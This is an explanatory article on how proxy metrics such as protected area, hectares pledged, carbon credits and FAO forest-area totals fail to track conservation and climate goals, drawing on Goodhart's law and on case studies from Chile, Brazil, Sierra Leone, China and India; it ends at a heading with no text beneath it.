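# Proxy metrics in ecosystem management: how carbon and biodiversity targets go wrong

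## What is a proxy metric, and why does aiming at one go wrong?

In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, the main global treaty on conserving nature, set a target of protecting at least 17% of the world's land by 2020. *Prevent perverse outcomes from global protected area policy*, by Barnes, Glew and colleagues, reports that at least 40% of countries had reached that share of their own territory. Yet over the previous decade, the network's coverage of the world's different ecosystems had improved only slightly, and no more than if governments had placed the new reserves at random.

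The protected percentage is a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure. In ecosystem management, governments, companies and charities count hectares protected, trees planted, tonnes of carbon credited and species recorded, and they give out money and praise based on these counts. The outcomes they want are forests that persist, animals that do not die out and a climate that warms less. These outcomes often improve as the counts rise, but sometimes people raise a count while the outcome stays the same or gets worse.

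### Why managers use proxies

Carbon has a natural unit, since a tonne of it is the same quantity in a peat bog as in a pine plantation. Reducing biodiversity to one variable, by contrast, loses a great deal of information, according to a commentary from the University of Oxford.

Biodiversity is the variety of life at every level, from the genes within a species to whole ecosystems. It "does not lend itself to a single number", according to Andy Purvis, a biodiversity researcher who spoke at the forum behind the National Academy of Sciences' *Measuring Biodiversity for Addressing the Global Biodiversity Crisis* (2025). That volume describes one measurement scheme with six classes of variable: genetic composition, species populations, species traits, community composition, ecosystem structure and ecosystem function. Each class allows many measurements, which can give different results. For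 example, a wood can keep all its bird species while the number of birds halves.

People still want a single number for nature. Companies that buy biodiversity credits, which are certificates that finance the recovery of nature, need something to count. *What is a unit of nature?*, by Wauchope, zu Ermgassen and colleagues, examines how this young market has tried to define that unit. People want a single number partly because they have to make choices. Braganza (2022) points out in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* that making a decision means ranking the options on a single scale. An agency that can afford only one of five candidate reserves has to rank them, whatever it knows about their beetles and soils.

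Governments have to make conservation decisions long before they can see the outcomes. The Red List, the standard global register of extinction risk, assesses a species' decline over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer, up to a hundred years. A minister who protects a forest this year may leave office long before anyone can tell whether its slow-breeding animals have recovered.

Cost is another reason to use proxies. Nicholson, Collen and colleagues (2012) note in *Making Robust Policy Decisions Using Global Biodiversity Indicators* that an indicator that tracks biodiversity well may need data that are expensive or hard to collect, while one that agencies can compute from existing data may track it poorly. Area protected is cheap to measure and easy to compare between countries. Barnes and colleagues want to abandon it as a target, but they concede that it has been a powerful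 motivator and that a shared number can get very different governments to work toward the same goal. Managers cannot do without proxies, so the practical problem is what happens to a proxy when people are pressed to meet it as a target.

### Goodhart's law

The best-known account of that problem comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly, so many picked a measure of the money supply that had moved steadily with national income and tried to control that. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the worst failures tended to be in whichever measure a country had targeted. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, remarked that year, half as a joke, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

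Most people know Goodhart's law in a later wording by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". She wrote this in *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper about the audit of British universities.

The social scientist Donald Campbell arguably reached the idea before Goodhart, as *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) notes. Goodhart and Strathern describe a measure that stops working, but Campbell argued that relying on the measure also damages what it is meant to track. The more people use a social indicator to make decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples was the pressure on police forces to raise the share of crimes they solved. A burglar could earn a lighter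 sentence by confessing to many old burglaries, possibly including some that other people had committed, which raised the share of crimes solved but made justice worse.

Many measures still work after they become targets, so calling Goodhart's law a "law" overstates it. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits the spread of metrics with real improvements in medicine, public safety and schooling. But conservation scientists have found the idea useful enough to apply to their own indicators. In 2011, the ecologist Adrian Newton applied it to measures of global biodiversity loss. Barnes and colleagues applied it to protected area, arguing that once the percentage of area protected became the working target, effort shifted from protecting species to raising the percentage.

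### Four ways for the link to break

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms by which a metric can stop tracking a goal. They imagine a regulator who cares about the goal but can see only the metric, and who accepts only states of the world in which the metric exceeds some threshold. The regulator pushes harder on the metric by raising the threshold. Each mechanism can be illustrated with an invented example from ecology.

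Regressional failure comes from noise in the proxy. Choosing whatever scores highest partly selects for error, so the true value of what is chosen tends to be lower than its score suggests. For example, if an agency ranks woods by a single morning's bird count, some will rank near the top because the counters happened to see more birds than usual that morning.

Extremal failure occurs when someone pushes a proxy far beyond its ordinary range and its link to the goal breaks. Suppose more tree cover goes with more birds across a landscape of pasture and scattered woods. A manager who extrapolates from this and plants until the canopy closes may lose every bird that needed the glades. Manheim and Garrabrant trace such failures to two sources. The manager may have fitted too simple a model, such as a straight line for a relationship that looks straight only over the observed range. Or the system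 may work differently past some threshold, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than its design allows. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of goal-directed systems, compares regressional failure to interpolation and extremal failure to extrapolation. It describes extremal failure as harder to anticipate, because behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

Causal failure occurs when a proxy has moved with the goal but does not cause it, so raising the proxy does not advance the goal. Otters do well in clean rivers, so their number is a fair guide to water quality. If a manager releases captive-bred otters into a dirty river, the number goes up but the water stays dirty. The manager's statistics may have been correct, since the release itself broke the correlation. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a planner who uses a sound model of wind speeds to build windmills,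 and builds so many that they change the wind.

The remaining type is adversarial failure, in which people or programs with other aims exploit the proxy to collect its reward. For example, if a scheme pays landowners for the increase in wildflowers between two surveys, a landowner can mow just before the first survey to lower the starting count. Sometimes the payment creates the motive to do this, though some people had other aims all along.

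Several of these failures often occur at once. The online post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the "adversarial" category is too broad to be very useful, and that regressional failure does not feel like what the original law was about. The second objection is fair as history, because Goodhart attributed much of the monetary breakdown to banks changing how they competed for deposits, whereas a bird count that is high by chance misleads even if nobody reacts to it. Regressional failure still belongs on a manager's list because it affects every inexact metric.

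### How much of a high score is luck

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Manheim and Garrabrant model it in one line: the metric equals the goal plus random error. For a set of candidate sites, write

P = G + E

where P is a site's proxy score, G its true value, and E an error that averages zero and is independent of G. Let G and E both follow bell curves (normal distributions). The best estimate of the true value of a site with score P is then

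expected G = m + [V_G / (V_G + V_E)] × (P − m)

where m is the average over all the sites, V_G is the variance of the true values (a measure of their spread) and V_E is the variance of the errors. When the two variances are equal, the fraction in brackets is one half. So half of a chosen site's apparent superiority is, on average, error. The reason is symmetry: a site can score high because it is good or because the error was kind, and if both vary equally, a high score is equally strong evidence of each.

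Suppose the average score is 50 and the agency buys a site that scored 80. It should expect 15 of the 30 extra points to be real, so its estimate of the true value should be 65. If it surveys the site again, it should expect a score of about 65, and it may conclude that the new reserve is in decline when nothing there has changed.

*Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest of the four failures to beat, by "just" using Bayes' rule, which here means shrinking each score towards the average by the fraction in the formula. If every site's score carries the same amount of error, shrinking doesn't change the ranking, so the agency buys the same site but no longer expects too much of it. The choice can change when some surveys are more accurate than others. Suppose V_G and the error variance of a single survey are both 225, and a rival site scores 70 as the average of nine independent surveys. Averaging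 cuts its error variance to 25, which raises the fraction to 0.9 and gives an expected true value of 68. The rival is therefore a better buy than the site that scored 80 on a single survey, which has an expected true value of 65.

All this assumes bell-shaped errors, under which a higher score still means a better site on average. Errors that are occasionally enormous are more dangerous. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that whether over-optimizing a measure is merely useless or harmful depends on the tail of the error distribution, which is how likely very large errors are.

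### Compared with what?

Even with a perfect count of standing trees, we wouldn't know whether a policy had helped keep them standing. Four linked terms address that question, and a single invented forest can illustrate all of them.

A government turns 1,000 hectares of forest into a reserve, and ten years later 950 hectares still stand. If it had done nothing, 900 would still stand. This outcome is called the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the policy or project. The official statistic for area protected is 1,000 hectares, but the conservation impact, which is the loss avoided or recovery gained relative to the counterfactual, is 50 hectares.

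Suppose the government now sells credits for the forest it saved. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so the scheme calculates credits from a baseline, which is a reference level or scenario. If the baseline predicts that only 700 hectares would have survived, the scheme issues credits for 250 hectares. Only 50 of those hectares have additionality, which means that the benefit would not have occurred without the payment or rule. The other 200 would have stood anyway. Issuing more credits than the real benefit warrants, in this case five times as many, is called over-crediting.

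The calculation depends on the 900, which researchers have to estimate. They often do this by comparing the protected forest with unprotected forest that resembles it in other respects, such as slope and distance from a road. Barnes and colleagues recommend this kind of matching as a feasible first step for all forest reserves. The estimate is only as good as the match. Making this estimate is also a separate task from counting what lives in the forest. In the framework of Wauchope and colleagues, a credit scheme must quantify biodiversity, detect an improvement in it, and then attribute the improvement to the investment.

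### Poor metrics and spoiled ones

A proxy metric can mislead because it never tracked the goal well, or because it stopped tracking the goal once people began to aim at the metric, and the two problems look alike to an outside observer.

Area protected was a poor metric from the start. Nicholson and colleagues modelled 53 species of large mammal in sub-Saharan Africa under four policies: continue as before, expand reserves to 17% of each country, manage existing reserves better, or both expand and manage better. In the model, expansion alone brought negligible benefit over continuing as before, because animals kept declining inside badly run reserves. Better management did far more. A government guided by area would still have chosen expansion. The size of the gain from management depends on the model's assumption that good management stops the declines. Even without that assumption, area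 doesn't measure what happens inside a reserve. Barnes and colleagues compare using this metric to monitoring health care by the number of hospital beds, without checking whether there are trained staff or whether patients live.

Central banks chose Goodhart's monetary measures because they had tracked national income well, but the measures became unreliable once they were used as targets. Barnes and colleagues think the same has happened to the area target, which was a weak proxy to begin with, because governments that earn credit for the percentage of area they protect have reason to put large reserves wherever protection costs them least. Showing this would take evidence that new reserves did less good per hectare after governments adopted the target than before. A weak link between area and conservation impact today isn't enough, since the link may have been just as weak before the target.

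Poor and spoiled metrics also need different repairs. A poor metric needs better measurement, such as a survey of animals inside the reserves. More precision may do little for a spoiled metric, because the people who learned to game the old number have the same reasons to game the new one.

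## Do tree-planting pledges and subsidies restore forests?

In 2011 the German government and the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) launched the Bonn Challenge. The goal is for countries to restore forest on 350 million hectares of degraded land by 2030, an area slightly larger than India. Like the target for protected land, it measures success by area. By 2019, 43 tropical and subtropical countries had pledged to restore 292 million hectares under the Bonn Challenge and other schemes, according to a tally by two researchers in The Conversation.

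### What a pledge can count

A government can meet its pledge in three ways. It can let natural forest grow back, sometimes helped by planting native trees. It can mix trees with crops (agroforestry). Or it can plant a monoculture plantation, a stand of one species such as eucalyptus, which a company typically fells and replants every 10 to 20 years. Plantations count toward the pledge because they usually meet the United Nations' definition of a forest, which sets minimums for area, tree height and canopy cover.

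In *Restoring natural forests is the best way to remove atmospheric carbon*, Lewis, Wheeler and Mitchard (2019) examined the plans of the 24 countries that had published them, which cover two thirds of the pledged area. These countries had assigned 45% of the land to plantations, 21% to agroforestry and only 34% to natural forest. They argue that few people would consider growing eucalyptus for paper mills to be forest restoration, and they want the definition of restoration to exclude it.

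Newer figures look similar, though they may rest on the same plans. A review led by Pedro Brancalion of the University of São Paulo found that commercial plantations of non-native species make up nearly half of Bonn Challenge commitments, according to a summary by Rhett Butler, founder of the environmental news site Mongabay. Stanford University's *Poorly designed tree-planting campaigns could do more harm than good* gives a higher figure of nearly 80% for plantations and tree crops together, but the shares that Lewis and colleagues found for plantations and agroforestry add up to 66%. The higher figure may come from mistakenly adding the 45% for plantations to the 34% for natural forest, which gives 79%.

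A 2025 review by Adrien Peroches and colleagues examined what 26 tree-planting initiatives in five Congo Basin countries had actually done. Mongabay reports that nearly two thirds favoured exotic species, mainly because these grow faster, need less care and have seeds that are easier to obtain. Few initiatives tracked whether the trees survived or how much carbon they stored, and most lasted less than five years. Donors often wanted quick, countable results such as trees planted and hectares covered. The review relied on published accounts and left out state-led and private projects, so its findings may not hold for all planting in the region.

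### Why harvested plantations store little carbon

Lewis and colleagues estimated how much carbon each use of the land would add by 2100, after subtracting the carbon it already held.

| Use of the land | Share of planned area | Carbon gained per hectare | Carbon gained if all 350 million hectares were used this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural forest | 34% | 120 tonnes | 42 billion tonnes |
| Agroforestry | 21% | 19 tonnes | 6.8 billion tonnes |
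| Monoculture plantation | 45% | 3 tonnes | 1.1 billion tonnes |

The full area would take up 16 billion tonnes under the mix countries had planned. The per-hectare figures imply that about 14 billion would come from the third of the land left to natural forest, and only about half a billion from the much larger area of plantations.

The plantation figure is low because the trees are harvested. Young plantations grow fast and can take up as much as 5 tonnes of carbon per hectare each year. But most of the harvested wood becomes paper and chipboard. These soon decompose, as does the waste left on the ground, and the carbon returns to the air.

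Suppose a plantation gains 5 tonnes of carbon per hectare each year and its owner fells it every ten years. The stand's carbon rises from 0 to 50 tonnes per hectare in each cycle and averages 25. If the owner cleared scrub that held 22 tonnes, the lasting gain is 3 tonnes, however many times the owner replants. A regrowing tropical forest, by contrast, keeps adding carbon and can hold as much as a mature forest after about 70 years. After eight years, though, the plantation might well hold more carbon than the regrowing forest.

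The estimate for natural forest assumes that governments protect it until 2100. If they kept their planned mix but converted the regrown forest to bioenergy crops after 2050, the total would fall from 16 billion tonnes to 3 billion. The estimates also count only the carbon in living trees, not in wood products. This omission matters for plantations that supply timber for buildings, but not for those that supply paper mills. A timber beam can hold its carbon for half a century or longer, according to *Carbon accumulation is a key but incomplete criterion for restoring tree cover*, an article by scientists who compiled 4,756 measurements of carbon in monocultures. They think that, with such products counted, some plantations might benefit the climate more than unharvested forest, but they call the fate of the harvested carbon an open question.

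### Chile's planting subsidy

From 1974 to 2012, Chile paid landowners to plant trees under Decree Law 701. The government covered 75% of the cost of establishing a plantation and gave further support for managing it. Several other South American countries modelled policies on the law. In 2020, Robert Heilmayr, Cristian Echeverría and Eric Lambin published what Stanford University describes as the first rigorous analysis of the effects of such a subsidy.

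To estimate what would have happened without the subsidy, the researchers sampled satellite maps of land use in 1986, 2001 and 2011 at about 112,000 points across central and southern Chile. They used these data to estimate how the profit from plantations, farming and native forest affected the chance that an owner would convert land from one use to another. They then simulated land use from 1986 to 2011 a thousand times with the subsidy and a thousand times without it. In a third set of simulations, they kept the subsidy but made land covered by native forest ineligible.

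| Simulated change, 1986–2011 | Subsidy as it operated | No subsidy | Subsidy with native forest excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plantations (hectares) | +1,266,000 | +1,225,000 | +1,254,000 |
| Native forest (hectares) | −260,000 | −248,000 | −249,000 |
| Carbon in vegetation above ground (tonnes) | +9.40 million | +9.44 million | +10.02 million |

The area of plantations roughly doubled over the period, but the subsidy caused only about 42,000 hectares, or 3%, of the increase. Plantation forestry was profitable enough that owners would have planted the rest anyway. Counting every hectare the law paid for as its effect would therefore greatly overstate what it achieved. Because so little of the planting was additional, each extra hectare cost the government an estimated 30 times the average payment of $447.

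The subsidy also reduced Chile's native forest by about 12,000 hectares. Most of this loss occurred because landowners replaced forest with plantations, and some because they planted on scrub and poor farmland where forest would otherwise have grown back. Overall, the subsidy reduced above-ground carbon by about 46,000 tonnes. This is smaller than the simulations' margin of error of 87,000 tonnes, so it is reasonable to conclude that the subsidy did not increase carbon storage.

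The reason is that the plantations often replaced vegetation that held more carbon. In the rainforests of the Los Ríos region, the vegetation above ground holds an average of 146 tonnes of carbon per hectare, while nearby plantations average 37 over their harvest cycle. In some central regions of Chile, however, intensively managed plantations hold more carbon than the dry native woodland.

The researchers also pooled field studies and estimated that a site in native forest would have 14–41% more plant species than a comparable site in a plantation. In their model, the subsidy made species richness across the landscape decline slightly faster.

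The law restricted the use of subsidies on land that had originally been forest, but enforcement was lax and underfunded. In an adversarial failure, some owners got around the rule by clearing native forest, using the land for something else such as farming, and then planting trees on it. The third set of simulations suggests that, if native forest had been properly excluded, the subsidy would have added 573,000 tonnes of carbon compared with no subsidy and done 78% less harm to species richness.

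In the model, about 95% of Chile's forest loss between 1986 and 2011 would have happened without the subsidy. However, the simulations start 12 years after the law took effect, so they miss any earlier losses, and local studies found that owners were already converting a lot of native forest in the 1970s and early 1980s. The carbon figures also leave out soil and harvested wood.

### How plantations compare with native forests

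In *The ecosystem service and biodiversity contributions and trade-offs of contrasting forest restoration approaches* (2022), Hua and colleagues compared native forests with plantations using 25,950 matched pairs of data from 264 studies in 53 countries. Native forests stored more carbon and provided more water than plantations, and their advantage was especially clear in controlling soil erosion and supporting biodiversity. Young plantations with few species did particularly badly in dry regions. Plantations did better at producing wood.

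These results mean that a hectare of plantation and a hectare of native forest differ in value for most of the purposes restoration is supposed to serve, but a pledge that adds up hectares counts them equally. The results compare one kind of forest with another, so they don't mean that a plantation is worse than the bare field it might replace.

Water is the main complaint in Brazil's Jequitinhonha Valley, where the steelmaker Aperam grows eucalyptus for charcoal to replace coal in its furnaces. The soil scientist Vico Mendes Pereira Lima estimates that eucalyptus has lowered the groundwater beneath one plateau there by 4.5 metres since the mid-1970s, according to Mongabay's *Eucalyptus for Brazil’s steelmaking dries out communities in Minas Gerais* (2025). He blames the trees because rainfall hasn't changed in 70 years.

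*Dry Streams in an Ocean of Eucalyptus* (2026), a report by the campaign group Global Forest Coalition, which wants Aperam to stop expanding, adds that native vegetation on the plateau shrank from 86% of the area in 1973 to 25% in 2018. It also cites a 2019 survey in which 89% of local springs had dried up. Both figures fit Pereira Lima's explanation but don't show how much of the drying the eucalyptus caused.

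Aperam denies liability. Its plantations hold a certificate of sustainable management from the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), the main international certifier of forestry. But Mongabay reported that auditors working for the FSC found in 2024 that the company's environmental assessments were vague and did not address water depletion. Brazilian federal prosecutors are now investigating the plantations' social and environmental effects (Cavalcanti 2026, *MPF investiga impactos da expansão do eucalipto em comunidades*). In Aperam's defence, a representative told the German broadcaster DW that the trees it plants each year absorb 8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Even if that figure is right, it measures only how much carbon dioxide the trees take up, not how they affect the springs.

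### Planting for carbon credits

Aperam also sells carbon credits, but for biochar, a charcoal made from its eucalyptus waste that stores carbon in soil. Other companies sell credits for planting trees. *Seeing the forest from the trees*, an analysis of 212 such projects on the voluntary market, found that 32% planted only exotic species, 24% planted a mixture and 44% planted only native species. China accounts for much of the native share. Excluding Chinese projects, 42% planted only exotic species and 25% only native ones.

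A project that plants native species may still differ greatly from a natural forest. More than half of the native projects planted four species or fewer, and some plantations in Oceania counted as native because eucalyptus grows there naturally. A rule requiring native species would therefore still allow monocultures.

Crediting rules make some allowance for harvesting. A project that fells its trees can claim credits only up to the average carbon it is expected to hold over the long term, which deals with the problem in the invented example above. This limit matters because 90% of the exotic projects harvest timber, compared with 15% of the native ones. On average, the exotic projects were expected to remove 31% less carbon per hectare each year than the native ones.

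But correcting the carbon count doesn't give anyone a reason to restore a varied forest. Across the 212 projects, developers who planted fewer species tended to expect more carbon per hectare, probably because they picked fast-growing trees. Differences in climate may explain part of this pattern, but a developer paid by the tonne still has little reason to add slower-growing species. New Zealand's emissions trading scheme creates a similar incentive. It gives forest owners tradable units for the carbon their trees take up, and radiata pine, an introduced timber tree, takes up carbon much faster than young native forest.

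Additionality is a further problem. Many of the exotic projects belong to timber companies, and many of them would probably have gone ahead without carbon money, according to the analysis. The British company Miro, for example, has grown timber in Sierra Leone since 2012. In 2021 Verra, the largest certifier of forest credits, registered Miro's carbon project, "Reforestation of Degraded Lands in Sierra Leone", and Verra's rules allowed the project to claim credits for growth since 2016. The project has issued about 482,000 credits, each for a tonne of carbon dioxide, according to Hawwa and Maneschi (2026) in *Uprooted Promises*, a report by the campaigning research group Swedwatch and two partner organisations. A project document describes "high-quality commercial forestry plantations with short rotation species", as quoted by Lang (2026) in *The human rights impacts of Miro Forestry’s carbon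 tree plantation project*, a post on a blog critical of carbon offsets.

This history doesn't prove that Miro would have planted the same trees without credits, since a company can plant in the hope of selling credits later. Credits brought in a substantial share of Miro's 2024 earnings, $6.7 million of the more than $23 million it earned across Sierra Leone and Ghana, but timber could plausibly have paid for much of the planting. Verra has also phased out the project's method for calculating credits, because of the risk of overestimating the carbon and of losing it later. More than half of the 212 projects in *Seeing the forest from the trees* used the same method.

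Miro grows eucalyptus, acacia and gmelina, mostly as monocultures. Sierra Leone lists acacia and gmelina as invasive, but Verra accepted them for credits because it judged Miro was taking suitable measures to limit the harm. Residents told Hawwa and Maneschi that they had been farming and gathering food on some of the land that project documents describe as degraded.

The interviews took place in six villages, and Miro (2026) objects that this is too few to support broad conclusions about a company that leases land from 118 communities. South Pole (2026), the consultancy that developed the carbon project, points to independent audits and to residents' reports of more tree cover and cooler local temperatures. Neither the interviews nor the residents' reports can show how much carbon the project added.

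### The case for plantations

People need wood, and plantations are good at producing it. *Carbon accumulation is a key but incomplete criterion for restoring tree cover* argues that growing more wood on less land can relieve pressure on natural forests. Peroches made a similar case to Mongabay about the area around Kinshasa, a large city that needs a great deal of wood, some of which planted trees could supply.

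It is harder to establish whether plantations spare natural forest. In Chile, native forest shrank by 13% while the area of plantations doubled, so sparing isn't automatic. But native forest might have shrunk even more without the plantations. The Chilean model can't rule this out because it holds wood prices fixed. It therefore leaves out the possibility that plantations make wood cheaper and give owners less reason to log native forest. The modelers expect this effect to be small, since Chile has a small share of a world market that largely sets the price.

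Plantations can also grow where natural forest can't return unaided, for example because no seed trees survive nearby. This is a good reason to plant trees there, though a weaker reason to plant a single exotic species. A mixture of native trees may do more for wildlife, but foresters often don't know how to grow one and would need money to learn.

Lewis and colleagues accept that many landscapes need plantations. They propose that countries restore 350 million hectares of natural forest as part of a larger total that also includes plantations and agroforestry. They estimate that every extra 8.6 million hectares of natural forest, roughly the area of the island of Ireland, would store another billion tonnes of carbon by 2100.

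The IUCN, which helped launch the Bonn Challenge, now draws a similar distinction. *Improving tree planting practices*, a resolution from its 2025 congress in Abu Dhabi, acknowledges that people need plantations for fibre, fuel and timber. But it expresses concern about the growing number of large monocultures whose planters focus on the number of trees and pay little attention to species choice or aftercare. It asks for strict safeguards for biodiversity and local people in all forest restoration, including under the Bonn Challenge. It also calls on the IUCN's leadership and members to work with other bodies to distinguish plantations from natural forests.

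## How can forest area hold steady while natural forest is lost?

Governments usually quote total forest area, which includes both natural forests and plantations under a definition from the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO). Replacing a rainforest with a eucalyptus plantation therefore does not reduce a country's total forest area.

### What counts as forest

The FAO defines forest as land of more than half a hectare with trees taller than 5 metres and a canopy covering more than 10% of the ground. Land also qualifies if its trees can reach those thresholds where they stand. The definition excludes land used mainly for farming or towns, however many trees grow there. The FAO's explanatory notes, reproduced in the European Environment Agency's glossary entry *Forest*, add that land remains forest when it is temporarily without trees, for example after clear-cutting.

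*When is a forest a forest* (Chazdon, Brancalion and colleagues, 2016) reports that the FAO's 2015 assessment counted plantations of rubber, cork oak and Christmas trees as forest but left out oil palm, olives and fruit trees. A country could therefore replace rainforest with rubber without reducing its recorded forest area, although replacing rubber with oil palm counted as a loss.

The FAO adopted the first version of its forest definition in 1948, when governments feared wood shortages and wanted to know how much they could harvest. For that purpose, a felled stand that will grow back is still forest, and it matters little whether the trees were planted. Deforestation therefore means converting the land to another use. Chazdon and colleagues cite an estimate that Tanzania's forests could lose 88% of their trees without any measurable deforestation.

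### Net change, gross change and natural forest

A hypothetical country has 10 million hectares of natural forest and no plantations. The table shows four ways it could clear 2 million hectares of that forest. All figures are in millions of hectares.

| What happens to the land | Deforestation | Forest expansion | Net change in forest | Change in natural forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plantations replace the cleared forest | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
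| Ranches replace it | 2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Ranches replace it, and companies plant 2 million hectares of old farmland | 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Ranches replace it, and forest regrows by itself on 2 million hectares of old farmland | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In the first case, the government can truthfully report no deforestation and no change in forest area, even though a fifth of the natural forest is gone. Reporting gross deforestation instead of net change would reveal the loss in the third case but not in the first. In the fourth case, even the area of natural forest doesn't show that young regrowth has replaced old forest.

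The global figures come from the FAO's *Global Forest Resources Assessment 2025*, which covers 236 countries and areas and relies mainly on data from officials in each country. UN-REDD's *Global deforestation slows, but forests remain under pressure, FAO report shows* (2025) summarizes the main results. Between 2015 and 2025, the world lost 10.9 million hectares a year to deforestation and gained 6.78 million through forest expansion, a net loss of 4.12 million hectares a year.

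Net forest loss has slowed since the 1990s, when it was 10.7 million hectares a year. Nearly all of the improvement came from slower deforestation, not from new plantations. According to the assessment, deforestation in the 1990s ran at 17.6 million hectares a year, which implies that forest expanded by about 6.9 million hectares a year, almost the same as now. The net loss of natural forest, which the FAO calls "naturally regenerating forest", has also slowed significantly.

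Still, natural forest shrank by 324 million hectares, or about 8%, between 1990 and 2025. Planted forest now covers 312 million hectares, but the two numbers are close by coincidence, since the second is a total that includes forest planted by 1990. Plantations did not take over most of the lost land, since farming causes 86% of the world's deforestation, according to a figure cited in *GFC2020* by Bourgoin, Verhegghen and colleagues (2026), a paper describing a new forest map.

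Natural forest includes heavily logged forest, regrowth on abandoned fields, and forest whose origin nobody can determine. Primary forest, which shows no clear signs of human activity, covers 1.18 billion hectares, less than a third of all natural forest. A country that logged all its primary forest and let it grow back would report no loss of natural forest.

### How national definitions change the count

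In the 1990s the FAO lowered its thresholds for counting land as forest. The minimum canopy cover fell from 20% to 10%, the minimum tree height from 7 metres to 5, and the minimum area from one hectare to half a hectare. According to Chazdon and colleagues, this added about 300 million hectares to the world's recorded forest area, nearly as much as the natural forest lost since 1990. Australia, where trees often grow far apart, gained 118 million hectares from the change in definition alone.

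Countries also set their own thresholds. Côte d'Ivoire reports to the FAO using a minimum canopy cover of 30%, so it leaves out open woodland that other countries would count. Bourgoin and colleagues suggest this may be why their map, which uses the 10% threshold, shows more forest there than the government reports.

Money can influence the canopy-cover threshold a country chooses. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, a United Nations scheme that let rich countries pay for emission cuts in poorer ones, tree-planting projects could only use land that was not already forest. Chazdon and colleagues report that six countries, including Uganda, Ghana, India and Peru, raised the minimum canopy cover in their legal definitions of forest to make more land eligible. Sparse woodland no longer counted as forest, so developers could earn credits by planting trees on it. Few such projects went ahead,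 but the woodland remained outside the legal definition, which made it easier to convert to other uses.

Indonesia had the opposite problem. Its forestry department found that 70% of the land it had classed as forest in 1989 was ineligible for the scheme because it was still legally forest, with or without trees.

### China and India

Hainan, an island province in southern China, is the clearest real counterpart to the invented country. Between 1988 and 2005, its natural forest shrank by 22%, its rubber and pulpwood plantations more than quintupled, and its total forest cover stayed the same. In Xishuangbanna, in China's far southwest, rubber has replaced nearly all the natural forest. Chazdon and colleagues take both cases from local studies, and neither case shows what is happening in China as a whole today.

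National forest totals don't show whether natural forest is growing, stable or shrinking. China has 227 million hectares of forest and India 72.7 million, according to StudyIQ, an Indian exam-preparation site that reproduces the FAO's 2025 figures. India's forest is growing by 191,000 hectares a year, the third-largest gain of any country, which StudyIQ attributes partly to government planting drives. The ecologist William Laurance told Mongabay in 2017 that both India and China were using plantations to mask the loss of native forest.

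Across Asia, planted forest makes up 23% of forest area, compared with 8% worldwide, according to Legacy IAS's *Global Forest Resources Assessment 2025*, another set of exam notes.

Indian coverage also emphasized the country's rank. Krishi Jagran's *Deforestation slows globally, India moves up to 9th position in forest area* reports a rise from tenth place in the previous assessment. But the FAO warns against comparing figures from different assessments, because countries revise their earlier data each time. The change in rank may reflect better data, in India or elsewhere, as much as new trees.

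### Why satellite maps do not settle the matter

Satellites provide a check on what governments report, but they most easily detect tree cover, which includes some land that isn't forest and excludes some that is. The World Resources Institute's *Data & Methods* explains that the institute's widely used data count any woody vegetation at least 5 metres tall with a canopy density of at least 30%, including oil palm and apple orchards. When a company harvests a plantation, the data show a loss of tree cover, even if the company replants within months.

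Bourgoin and colleagues tried to map forest as the FAO defines it. They combined 35 existing datasets to map the world's tree cover in 2020, then excluded trees that were too short or stood on farms or in towns, which made up 578 million hectares, or 11% of all tree cover. They also added about 25 million hectares of forest that had no trees at the time because of felling or fire.

Their map shows 9.5% more forest than countries reported for 2020, but the map appears to be wrong. Experts inspected detailed images of more than 21,000 sample points and found that 18% of the area mapped as forest was not forest. The total they estimated from these points nearly matched the countries' own. Governments seem to report total forest area fairly accurately at the global level, and the main problem is that the total includes plantations.

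*GFC2020* doesn't separate natural from planted forest. *Natural forests of the world* (Neumann, Raichuk and colleagues, 2025) does, using a neural network trained on satellite images from each season of 2020, along with elevation and location, at 1.2 million sites. Plantations tend to have regular patterns and natural forests an uneven texture, and different kinds of vegetation change differently with the seasons. The network estimates the probability that each 10-metre square of land is natural forest.

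The map classified 92.2% of the land correctly when the researchers tested it on separate sites, three percentage points better than the next best map. About a tenth of what it marks as natural forest is something else, and it misses about 15% of natural forest overall and 30% in Africa. It also overestimates natural forest in Scandinavia, where foresters may let planted trees grow for up to a century, and it can misclassify cocoa grown under shade trees as natural forest.

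Natural forest has shrunk by about a quarter of a percent a year on average since 1990, so the difference between one year's map and the next could easily reflect these errors instead of real loss. The map is more useful as a baseline. If trees disappear from a site after 2020, an inspector can use it to check whether natural forest probably stood there. The map can't show what used to grow on land that a company had already converted by then.

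### The FAO's reply

In 2017 nearly 200 organisations signed an open letter asking the FAO to stop counting plantations as forest. Anssi Pekkarinen, an FAO official, told Mongabay that the agency had no plan to change its definition. He said that governments had agreed on it after long consultation, that many had adopted it for their own statistics, and that a broad definition suits most countries' needs. He added that countries must avoid clearing forest to make way for plantations.

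The FAO also denies that its definition gives "cover" for replacing natural forests with industrial plantations. It argues that classifying plantations as forest makes them more likely to fall under forest governance rules. It says planted forest should never replace primary forest.

The FAO's best defence is that it publishes figures for natural and planted forest separately, so anyone who reads past the headline can find the 324 million hectares. A narrower definition would also make it harder to compare today's figures with earlier ones. Chazdon, who criticises the definition, told Mongabay that countries exploit its vagueness and that this is "not really FAO's fault". Publishing separate figures is a weaker defence where a target uses only the total, because those figures then don't affect whether a government meets it.

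### Which figure do targets, laws and payments use?

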